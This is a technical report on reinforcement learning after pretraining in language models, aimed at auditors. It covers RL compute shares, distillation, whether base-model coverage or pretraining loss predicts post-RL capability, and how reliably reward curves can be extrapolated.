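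The growth in post-training has weakened the usual link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to new reasoning methods, which let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. For example, if GPT-4.5 had cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the new methods would match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments on so large a model.

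These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. If so, these models share one pretraining loss record, which can't show the 18 months of progress across them.

### Why the share is a poor measure of the gain

DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained 55 points on a mathematics test from RL that used 3.75% as many GPU-hours as its pretraining. Composer 1.5 gained 6 to 9 points on coding tests from post-training that used more compute than its pretraining. The tests and starting points differ, but the contrast is large enough to show that an auditor can't infer the size of a gain from the share of compute used after pretraining.

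Growth rates for RL compute can also mislead, because their effect on total training compute depends on how large RL's share already is. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. If the two stages are already equal, the same increase raises the total by a factor of 5.5. In 2025, Epoch AI expected that developers could not keep up their rate of growth in post-training for much more than a year, because post-training would soon make up most of the budget.

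The unit of measurement also matters, because RL uses hardware less efficiently than pretraining. Pretraining processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, but in RL the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed. For RL, it assumes 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in an appendix, which shows how uncertain such conversions are. If pretraining ran at 25% and RL at 10%, the 3.75% of GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero would be only 1.5% of the arithmetic operations.

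Baronio and colleagues give a simple model of where the hardware goes. Some chips generate attempts while others update the weights, and neither group should have to wait for the other. If each generating chip produces s_roll tokens per second, each training chip processes s_train tokens per second, and the model reads r tokens of new input for every token it writes, the two groups are in balance when

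(training chips) / (generating chips) = (1 + r) × s_roll / s_train

If s_roll is 1,000, s_train is 5,000 and r is 0.5, the ratio is 0.3, so about 77% of the chips only generate attempts. Faster generation therefore lets a developer do more RL with the same hardware. Baronio and colleagues doubled or tripled generation speed by using less precise arithmetic. Together with other improvements, this made their training steps six times faster than three months earlier. The same number of GPU-hours can therefore yield very different amounts of RL, even within one company.

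It's also unclear what belongs in the total. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Some of that spending presumably went to finding the RL recipe, but the final run's compute doesn't include it. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data.

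Moonshot had already trained the base model, Kimi K3, extensively with RL before Cognition began its own RL, so counting only Cognition's RL compute would miss Moonshot's.

### How much information RL provides

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a more basic reason why compute in the two stages isn't comparable. He compares how much a model could learn from each token in each stage.

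In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much of the text. Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of the run, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.1 nats.

In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns only at the end of an attempt whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is p, the result carries

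H(p) = -p log₂ p - (1 - p) log₂(1 - p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when it is 10% and 0.08 bits when it is 1%. The length of the attempt makes no difference. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on a typical AIME problem, so RL on such problems provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a model needs about a million tokens, which gives less than 0.000001 bits per token.

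On these figures, RL provides 30,000 to 3 million times less information per token than pretraining. Ord's summary gives a wider and more cautious range of 1,000 to 1 million.

He calls these numbers ceilings because a model may learn less than the data allow. Information also differs in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, whereas much of what pretraining teaches is detail such as the exact wording of an online comment. The parity experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues are an extreme example, in which RL needed few examples because the reward was directly relevant to the choice between a long answer and a short one.

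Developers can also get more than one bit from an attempt. Ord mentions partial credit, and Cursor has since used a richer method, described in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. When the model makes a mistake partway through a long attempt, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, the software inserts a short hint at that point and records how the hint changes the model's token probabilities. Training then moves the model towards producing those probabilities at that turn without the hint. This gives the model feedback on individual tokens as well as on the final result.

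Ord argues that RL succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. He expects gains to concentrate in the areas developers train on, with fewer unplanned abilities than when pretraining was the main source of progress. SWE-2.1's improvement in cybersecurity is only weak evidence against this, because exploiting software draws heavily on the coding skills that Cognition was training.

The argument also doesn't establish how fast the returns to RL diminish. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute per bit throughout training, a plot of performance against the logarithm of compute would shift to the right but keep its slope. Ord argues separately, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that the slope is shallow. Using OpenAI's published benchmark results, he estimates that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute.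 He concludes that the recent gains were feasible only because RL started from a very low base. A reply published by Epoch AI objects that the data on RL scaling are thin and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The SWE-2.1 result fits the reply better, but it can't settle the question without compute figures.

### Distillation

A developer can also obtain the results of RL without running any, through distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the output of another (the teacher). To distil reasoning, the developer has the teacher write out solutions to many problems, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest with supervised learning. The solutions contain working methods that the teacher already learned through RL, and the student gets a training signal on every token.

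DeepSeek's R1 paper describes fine-tuning several smaller open models, without RL, on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces from a stronger model. After this fine-tuning, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The original base model scored about 8% in the Qwen Pilot Team's experiments, although the test settings differed. DeepSeek also trained the same base model directly with RL for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0%. At this scale, then, training on a stronger model's solutions improved the model more than RL on its own attempts.

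This training took little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass over them would cover 4 billion tokens, or 0.04% of a 10-trillion-token pretraining run.

The student's records would show an unchanged pretraining curve and a short fine-tuning run with a falling loss. They would show no reward curve and zero RL compute. The RL that produced the ability would be in the records for the teacher, which may be another company's model.

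Even within one company, the training records can be split between models. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek used large-scale RL to train separate specialists from the same base model in areas such as mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. DeepSeek reports that models trained on these data performed only slightly below the specialists, and that further RL effectively closed the gap. An auditor who saw only the final model's logs would see this further RL but miss the RL used to train the specialists.

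A developer that distills a competitor's model has reason not to disclose it. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude models in a distillation campaign. They also mention that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude, but they put little weight on this because GLM-5 could have learned to do so from AI-generated text on the web. To find out whether a developer used distillation, an auditor would need to know where the fine-tuning data came from.

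## Does the pretrained model limit or predict what reinforcement learning can reach?

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model abilities that its base model lacked. Some think RL only makes existing abilities reliable, so a model that could solve a problem once in a thousand attempts learns to solve it nearly every time. If they are right, an auditor can sample many answers from the base model, count the problems it solves at least once, and use that count as an upper limit for the model after RL. If RL adds abilities, testing the base model gives no such limit.

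Even if the pretrained model doesn't limit what RL can reach, its pretraining loss might predict how well it will do after RL. The evidence is fairly strong, but it comes from experiments where researchers chose the later training themselves and kept it nearly the same for every model.

### The dispute over new abilities

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case that RL adds little in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They found that base models matched or exceeded RL-trained ones in pass@k when k was large, according to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mainly sharpens a model, shifting probability towards reasoning the base model already tends to produce.

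*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite, that models solved a wider range of problems after prolonged RL. Others take positions in between. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that RL can combine existing skills into new ones, while Sun and colleagues (2025) saw models improve suddenly on some problems and fail outright on others.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an existing ability. A language model gives almost every answer at least a tiny probability, so a base model would solve nearly anything with unlimited attempts. A limit based on the base model is therefore useful only if it holds for a number of attempts that an auditor can realistically run.

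### Coverage before and after RL

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found evidence for both sides in one set of experiments. They used GRPO to train the base model Qwen3-14B-Base and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, and added 5,000 programming problems in another Qwen run. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step. They sampled 1,024 answers to every question in six benchmarks before and after RL.

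| Starting model | RL training | Test | pass@1 before and after | pass@1024 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | mathematics | MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| Qwen | mathematics | AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen | mathematics | AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen | mathematics and code | CodeContests | 19.7% → 31.6% | 63.1% → 60.5% |
| Qwen | mathematics | BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
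| Qwen | mathematics and code | BoxNet | 3.8% → 11.2% | 34.0% → 67.0% |
| Gemma | mathematics | AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| Gemma | mathematics | BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

BoxNet is a planning task in which the model has to move coloured boxes to their targets. Neither training set was about this task, yet RL on mathematics raised Qwen's coverage from 34% to 51%, and adding code raised it to 67%. The base model's 34% was therefore not a limit on what RL could reach.

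Three RL runs, each tested on six benchmarks, give 18 comparisons between a starting model and its RL-trained version. The RL-trained model scored higher in 15 comparisons at pass@1, 15 at pass@64, and only 7 at pass@1024. Whether a study finds that RL widens or narrows coverage can therefore depend on how many attempts it allows.

Some of the changes at 1,024 attempts are too small to interpret. AIME has 30 questions a year, and Qwen's coverage on AIME 2024 fell from 27 questions to 25. The base model had solved one of the two lost questions in three of its 1,024 attempts and the other in only one. On AIME 2025, coverage rose from 23 questions to 25, but one of the two newly solved questions was answered correctly in only one attempt. Cheng and colleagues calculate that neither change is statistically significant.

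Lucky guesses can also inflate coverage when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time, and the Qwen base model reached 100% coverage with 1,024 attempts. High coverage on such tests therefore doesn't show that the base model can reach the answers by reasoning. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which comparisons of coverage changed when the researchers checked the reasoning as well as the final answer.

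Program code is harder to guess, and RL sometimes greatly changed the success rate on individual coding problems. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The Qwen base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, for instance by sorting the list first. After RL on mathematics and code, all 1,024 attempts failed because every program was too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the base model never succeeded and the RL-trained model succeeded 74 times. Across all 377 problems, the RL-trained model solved 12 that the base model never solved and failed on 22 that the base model had solved.

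Cheng and colleagues checked whether the models were using new methods by having a language model sort answers to 240 questions by strategy. With 16 answers per question, the average number of strategies fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 after RL on mathematics. But 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

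### Why old strategies can still produce new results

Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL could produce both the gains and the losses without teaching the model new strategies. In their simplified model of reasoning, a language model chooses a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. RL makes the model more likely to choose strategies that work on the training problems, and this preference carries over more strongly to problems that are more like the training ones.

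In the limiting case, RL leaves the model with a favoured set of strategies S for a new problem and keeps their relative probabilities unchanged. If M is the set of strategies that work on that problem, and π₀ denotes the base model's probabilities, the chance of choosing a working strategy after RL is

π₀(S and M) / π₀(S)

where "S and M" means the strategies that belong to both sets. For example, the base model might choose the only working strategy 0.01% of the time. If S contains that strategy and an equally rare one that fails, the model chooses the working strategy 50% of the time after RL. The base model would have found it within 1,024 attempts in only about 10% of tests. If S contains no working strategy, the chance after RL is zero.

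So even if RL only reweights what the base model can already do, the base model's pass@1024 is not an upper limit on the finished model's performance. The auditor's problem therefore depends less on the academic dispute. The proof can't settle that dispute, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies.

One BoxNet problem shows how large such a change can be. Gemma had to deliver three boxes, moving one of them to an adjacent square first. It failed in all 1,024 attempts before RL and succeeded in 749 after it. The 1,024 failures put the 95% upper limit on its chance of success before RL at about 0.29%. They can't show whether the ability was absent or only very rare, but either way an auditor would have concluded from them that Gemma was very unlikely to solve the problem.

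A looser rule did hold in these runs. In all 18 comparisons, the starting model's pass@16 was higher than the RL-trained model's pass@1. But the runs were short, and the rule can fail when a model is instead fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen base model on 40,000 solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, its single-attempt score on AIME 2025 reached 48.7%, higher than the base model's pass@64 of 46.0%, although the fine-tuned model was allowed longer answers.

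### The effect of training before RL

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suggest that sharpening comes partly from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that usually precedes RL. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and, from each checkpoint saved along the way, tried RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, RL alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after SFT raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

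But SFT can't be the only cause, because Cheng and colleagues applied RL directly to the Qwen base model and its pass@1024 still fell on MATH500 and AIME 2024. The number of attempts probably explains part of the difference, since Bansal and colleagues used 32, and Qwen's coverage on those two tests rose at both 16 and 64.

Their results may also overstate the expansion. The base checkpoints couldn't reliably follow question-and-answer instructions, so the team put eight worked examples in each prompt. RL also rewarded the right format, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to present answers correctly.

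After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% in the runs that succeeded. But between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve when only the random seed changed. The same checkpoint, with the same pretraining loss, could therefore improve about ninefold or not at all.

### Predicting the result of RL from pretraining loss

The best evidence that loss predicts the result of RL comes from Shen and colleagues' work on chess, which they chose because small models can learn it and a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, written in a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They then applied the same SFT recipe, followed by GRPO, to checkpoints at four sizes between 20 and 680 million parameters, for 36 RL runs in total.

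In SFT, the models learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In RL, they solved chess puzzles and earned a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was correct. The researchers tested the models on separate puzzles and fitted their results with a joint law for pretraining and RL:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL - log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, L is the pretraining loss on held-out games, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the compute used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. f(L) is the score a model reaches when C_RL equals C_ref, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C_RL.

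For a reference amount of 10^20 floating-point operations, the fitted curve on puzzles of medium difficulty is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 e^(-12.85 L)

A model with a loss of 0.55 would solve about 14% of the puzzles after that much RL, and a model with a loss of 0.50 would solve about 24%. So a fairly small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in the final score.

The rank correlation between loss and score, which would be 1 if lower loss always meant a higher score, was 0.92 before RL began, 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute considered, and 0.99 at the largest. Loss was therefore a better guide to the score after a lot of RL than before any. The gain from additional RL depended more on the amount of pretraining data than on model size. Ten times as many pretraining tokens raised g by roughly 1.7 percentage points.

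Shen and colleagues tested the law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the other 35. When they supplied only the model's size and number of tokens, and estimated its loss from a scaling law, the typical error was 1.9 percentage points. Using the measured loss instead nearly halved the error, to 1.0 point. When they left out all runs of the largest size and predicted them from the smaller models, the error was 4.8 points.

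They also tested the pattern on language by pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens, most of them mathematical, and putting 14 checkpoints from the run through the same SFT and RL. Checkpoints with lower loss again did better on mathematics problems after RL, and checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster. Cursor similarly found that a lower pretraining loss helped RL for Composer 2.

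The mathematics check is weaker evidence than the chess experiments. All 14 checkpoints come from one run, in which the loss falls as the number of tokens rises, so anything else that improves steadily during pretraining would predict the result equally well. The chess runs separate these factors better because they include models of different sizes. But they used only one kind of text, one SFT recipe and one RL algorithm. On easy puzzles, the relation between pretraining and the gain from RL no longer held as the stronger models approached the maximum score. Shen and colleagues say that their numbers apply to a controlled setting and are not predictions for language models.

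Their law also covers only single attempts. For the larger chess models, pass@16 hardly changed during RL, and additional pretraining often raised it more. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% to one of the model's top three choices, but it also reinforced wrong moves. A move with a 4% probability before RL would appear at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so an auditor who sampled the pretrained model repeatedly could have found many of these correct moves.

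### When a lower loss doesn't lead to a better model

The relation may not hold when developers change something about pretraining other than its scale. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* by varying weight decay, a setting that makes the optimiser shrink every weight slightly at each training step. They pretrained models with different amounts of it and compared them after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

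| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest loss | Weight decay with the best score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest loss was not the best one after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay leaves a model more adaptable. Their results show that changing this one common setting can raise the base model's loss and still improve the finished model. The experiments used SFT for the later training, so they don't show that the same reversal happens with RL.

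Bansal and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining data matters too. RL alone gave their one-billion-parameter model only modest gains on MATH, a set of competition problems. A four-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same data scored higher both before and after RL, but its gain from RL was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain much larger. To anticipate the larger gain, an auditor would need to know the data mixture as well as the average loss.

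Very long pretraining may also do harm. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists five studies in which better next-token prediction didn't reliably lead to better results later. One of these, by Springer and colleagues (2025), concerns overtraining, which means training a small model on far more tokens than the scaling laws recommend. But in the mathematics check by Shen and colleagues, the model was still improving at 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the usual recommendation.

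Testing the model after SFT doesn't fully solve the problem, because single-attempt scores (pass@1) can also mislead at that stage. In the chess experiments, SFT on bare solutions gave higher pass@1 than SFT with written-out continuations. But the continuations gave the larger models higher pass@16, and Shen and colleagues chose that version as the starting point for RL.

### Coverage, pass@k and entropy as predictors

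Chen and colleagues explain mathematically why loss can fail as a predictor and propose a measure that focuses on rare good answers. RL can only reward answers that the model writes, so good answers must be probable enough to appear among its attempts. Because loss is an average, it can obscure the answers that almost never appear.

Their measure, the coverage profile, compares the model with the data it learned from:

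Cov_N = the probability that π_D(y|x) / π(y|x) ≥ N

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the data, π_D(y|x) is the probability of that answer in the data and π(y|x) is its probability under the model. Cov_N is the share of the data's answers that are at least N times less likely under the model than in the data, so a lower value is better.

Two models with the same loss can have very different coverage profiles. Suppose model A gives every answer half the probability it has in the data, which puts its loss 0.69 nats per answer above the ideal. Model B gives 95% of the answers almost the right probability and makes the other 5% a million times too rare. Its loss is also above the ideal by 0.05 × ln(1,000,000) = 0.69 nats. For N = 1,000, the coverage profile is zero for model A and 5% for model B. With a thousand attempts, model A has a good chance of producing any answer that is reasonably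 common in the data. Model B will almost never produce the answers it makes too rare, so RL would have nothing to reinforce on problems that depend on them.

Loss does place some limit on how bad coverage can be. Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ D / ln(N/e)

where D is the loss per answer above the ideal. In the example, D is 0.69 and N is 1,000, so at most 12% of the answers can be this badly covered. But D adds up over all the tokens in an answer. If a model's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the ideal and its answers are 10,000 tokens long, D is 100 and the formula gives a limit far above 100%, which is useless. For long reasoning, a low average loss therefore guarantees very little.

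Models usually do better than this worst case. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training tends to improve coverage faster than it improves the loss, which may be why loss predicts so well in experiments such as those on chess. But when they trained small models on a graph problem, coverage sometimes got worse even as the loss kept getting closer to its ideal value, and the checkpoint closest to the ideal loss was not the best one when the model had many attempts.

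The coverage theory is more complete for choosing the best of N answers than for RL. The coverage profile also usually can't be measured directly, because nobody knows the true probability of each answer in the data.

An auditor can, however, measure the base model's pass@k on problems with checkable answers. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and MATH. One reason to expect this with GRPO is that it gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. With groups of 16 attempts, the share containing at least one success is the base model's pass@16 on the training problems. That share is about 15% if the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, but only 1.6% if the chance is 0.1%.

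This also explains why pass@k on the target task can miss later gains. The Qwen model improved on BoxNet by training on mathematics and code problems, which it already solved often enough to learn from. Its pass@k on those problems would have shown that it could learn from them through RL, but not that the improvement would extend to moving boxes.

Entropy, which describes how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is easier to measure than pass@k because it needs no answer checker. A model with very low entropy before RL writes nearly the same answer every time, so its attempts tend to succeed or fail together and give GRPO little training signal. High entropy is less informative, since a model can produce many different wrong answers. It makes sense to use entropy alongside pass@k as a warning that RL may stall, rather than as a measure of how far RL can go.

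All of these measurements require access to the base model itself. An auditor who has only the loss record can't calculate any of them.

### Using the loss record when the later training is unknown

The evidence for and against prediction conflicts less than it seems to, because the studies varied different things. Shen and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining and kept the later recipe fixed, and pretraining loss predicted the ranking of the finished models almost perfectly. Cheng and colleagues varied the later training and kept the base model fixed, so all their models shared one pretraining record. The Qwen base model's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 was 14.3%. Models trained from it scored 33.1% with RL on mathematics, 46.2% with RL on mathematics and code, and 63.0% with fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions.

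An auditor applying the joint law would need to know the RL compute. Published figures and estimates for training after pretraining range from about 1% to about 570% of pretraining compute, a span of about 2.8 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase in RL compute added 5 percentage points, the law's predictions would span about 14 points across that range, even if the rest of the law were exactly right.

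Not knowing the recipe is a bigger problem, because the functions f and g apply only to the recipe they were fitted to. To estimate them for a commercial model, an auditor would need results from several models that its developer pretrained to different losses and then post-trained in the same way. The developer may have such results from smaller experiments, but the loss record doesn't include them.

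The record is more useful for comparing a developer's successive models. If a new base model has a lower loss than the previous one on the same held-out text, and the developer plans to apply at least as much post-training, the auditor should expect the finished model to be more capable. The previous model's test results are then no longer an upper limit on what the new model can do. An unchanged loss does not rule out a gain in capability, as the jump from SWE-2 to SWE-2.1 showed.

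## Can a reinforcement-learning record be extrapolated to a final score?

An RL run produces its own record, the reward curve. If reward curves were as regular as pretraining loss, an auditor could predict a run's final score from its early part. Researchers have found that this can work for a stable recipe, on tasks like those in training, up to about two or three times the compute used for the fit. Setting an upper limit on the score is harder, because the same early curve can fit several very different final scores.

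### The sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how RL results grow with compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They fitted the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_C is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R_0 is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81 times as much compute if B is 1, and 9 times as much if B is 2.

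The team usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. During that period, roughly the first pass through the training problems, the pass rate rises quickly and doesn't follow the later curve.

In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the rest, up to 100,000. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the later scores stayed close to the prediction. The extrapolation succeeded, but there was little improvement left to predict. The fitted values of C_mid (10,909) and B (1.70) imply that the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The predicted rise was therefore at most about 3 percentage points, whatever the starting score.

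A run on a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, was a somewhat harder test. The team fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the score up to 45,000, and this prediction also held. Over that span, the curve rose from 90% to 98% of the total gain, which added at most 6 points to the score. Both forecasts started after the curve had begun to flatten, so they don't show that a record from the steep part of a run would have been enough to predict the rest.

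### Why the ceiling depends on the recipe

The ceiling A depends on the training setup as well as the base model. The program that generates attempts and the one that updates the weights give the same token slightly different probabilities because of small numerical differences, which distorts the probability ratios in the training formula. When Khatri and colleagues made both programs calculate the model's last layer in more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

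The starting model, the training problems and the pretraining record were all unchanged. An auditor who took 0.52 as this model's limit would have underestimated it by 9 points because of a numerical detail.

The effect also depended on the rest of the recipe. The team combined the precision change with several others in a recipe called ScaleRL. Removing only the precision change from ScaleRL made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it did make Scout's results worse. Other settings changed the ceiling even within ScaleRL:

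| ScaleRL run | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (C_mid) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (batch of 768 attempts, 14,000-token outputs) | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch of 512 attempts | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| Batch of 2,048 attempts | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Longer training length (32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

In three repeats of the same recipe, the fitted ceiling varied by at most ±0.015, so the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise. Larger batches and longer outputs each raised the ceiling by more than 0.02 but slowed early progress. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made about 70% of its total gain and the long-output run only about 12%. Someone comparing the two runs then could easily have preferred the recipe with the lower ceiling.

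Some runs also break down before they near a ceiling. A GRPO recipe based on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more of its attempts hit the length limit. A sigmoid fitted before then would have overestimated that run's final score. But the developer could return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a better recipe, so the score at which a run fails isn't an upper limit on what the model can reach.

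### Two fits to one short record

A short record can leave the ceiling poorly determined, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an auditor has the record of the first 4,000 GPU-hours of a run that started at a pass rate of 0.30. One sigmoid that fits this record has a ceiling of A = 0.61, with B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000. Another that fits has a ceiling of A = 0.80, with B = 0.786 and C_mid = 5,535.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, fit one | Pass rate, fit two |
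|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 4,000 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 8,000 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 16,000 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The two curves stay within about 0.01 of each other for the whole record, then end 15 points apart. By 4,000 hours, the model has made two thirds of its total gain according to the first curve, but less than half according to the second.

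More careful measurement would help only a little. With 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, the sampling error of one evaluation is up to about 0.4 percentage points. The curves are only 0.5 points apart at 3,000 hours, and closer for most of the time before that. Training also fluctuates from step to step, which makes a gap this small even harder to detect.

The record establishes a lower bound, since the model has already scored about 0.51. For an upper limit, an auditor should ask for the highest ceiling the data still allow, not just the best-fitting one. One way to find it is to fix the ceiling, A, at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn and refit the other parameters each time. If a ceiling of 0.9 fits nearly as well as one of 0.6, the record can't rule out 0.9.

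The fitting procedure can hide this problem. Khatri and colleagues searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so their method could not have returned a ceiling of 0.9. The restriction did no harm in a run that levelled off near 0.65, but with a short record it could make the ceiling look more certain than it is.

The choice of formula matters too, even with a long record. The team also fitted their largest run with a power law, R_C = A - D/C^B, where D is a constant. A fit to the readings between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer it for this run. But the team could tell which formula was right only because they had continued the run until it flattened.

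### The log-linear law

Many RL runs end before their curves flatten. For these, researchers often use a simpler law in which the score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R_0 + B_lin ln(C/C_ref)

B_lin is the slope, and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. Each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Shen and colleagues used this kind of line in their joint law for pretraining and RL because most of their runs covered only the early part of the curve.

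The log-linear law has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail for any score that can't exceed 100%. Its forecast can also be too low, because a sigmoid on a logarithmic scale keeps getting steeper until its midpoint, C_mid. A straight line fitted before that point underestimates the next part of the run. An auditor therefore can't treat the log-linear forecast as a cautious upper estimate without knowing whether the run has passed its midpoint.

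Cheng and colleagues tested both laws on their two Qwen runs, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code. They fitted the laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, for a total of nearly twice the GPU-hours used for the fit. They measured performance on public benchmarks, whereas Khatri's team used problems held out from the training set.

Both laws fitted the first 200 steps well. Over the extra training, their predictions remained reliable for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. The average over five benchmarks was also easier to predict than some of the individual scores, so an accurate forecast of an average doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast for the skill an auditor worries about.

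The two runs favoured different laws. The mathematics run kept closer to the log-linear forecast. The run that included code began to level off, and the sigmoid predicted its later scores better on most of the benchmarks. The fitted values for that run on AIME 2024 show how quickly the laws separate:

| GPU-hours | Log-linear forecast | Sigmoid forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000, close to the end of the fitted range | 45% | 44% |
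| 8,000 | 52% | 46% |
| 40,000 | 67% | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues also explain why a good fit doesn't show which law to use. In their simplified model of how RL changes a model's choice of strategy, they prove that both laws closely approximate progress over a short enough stretch of training.

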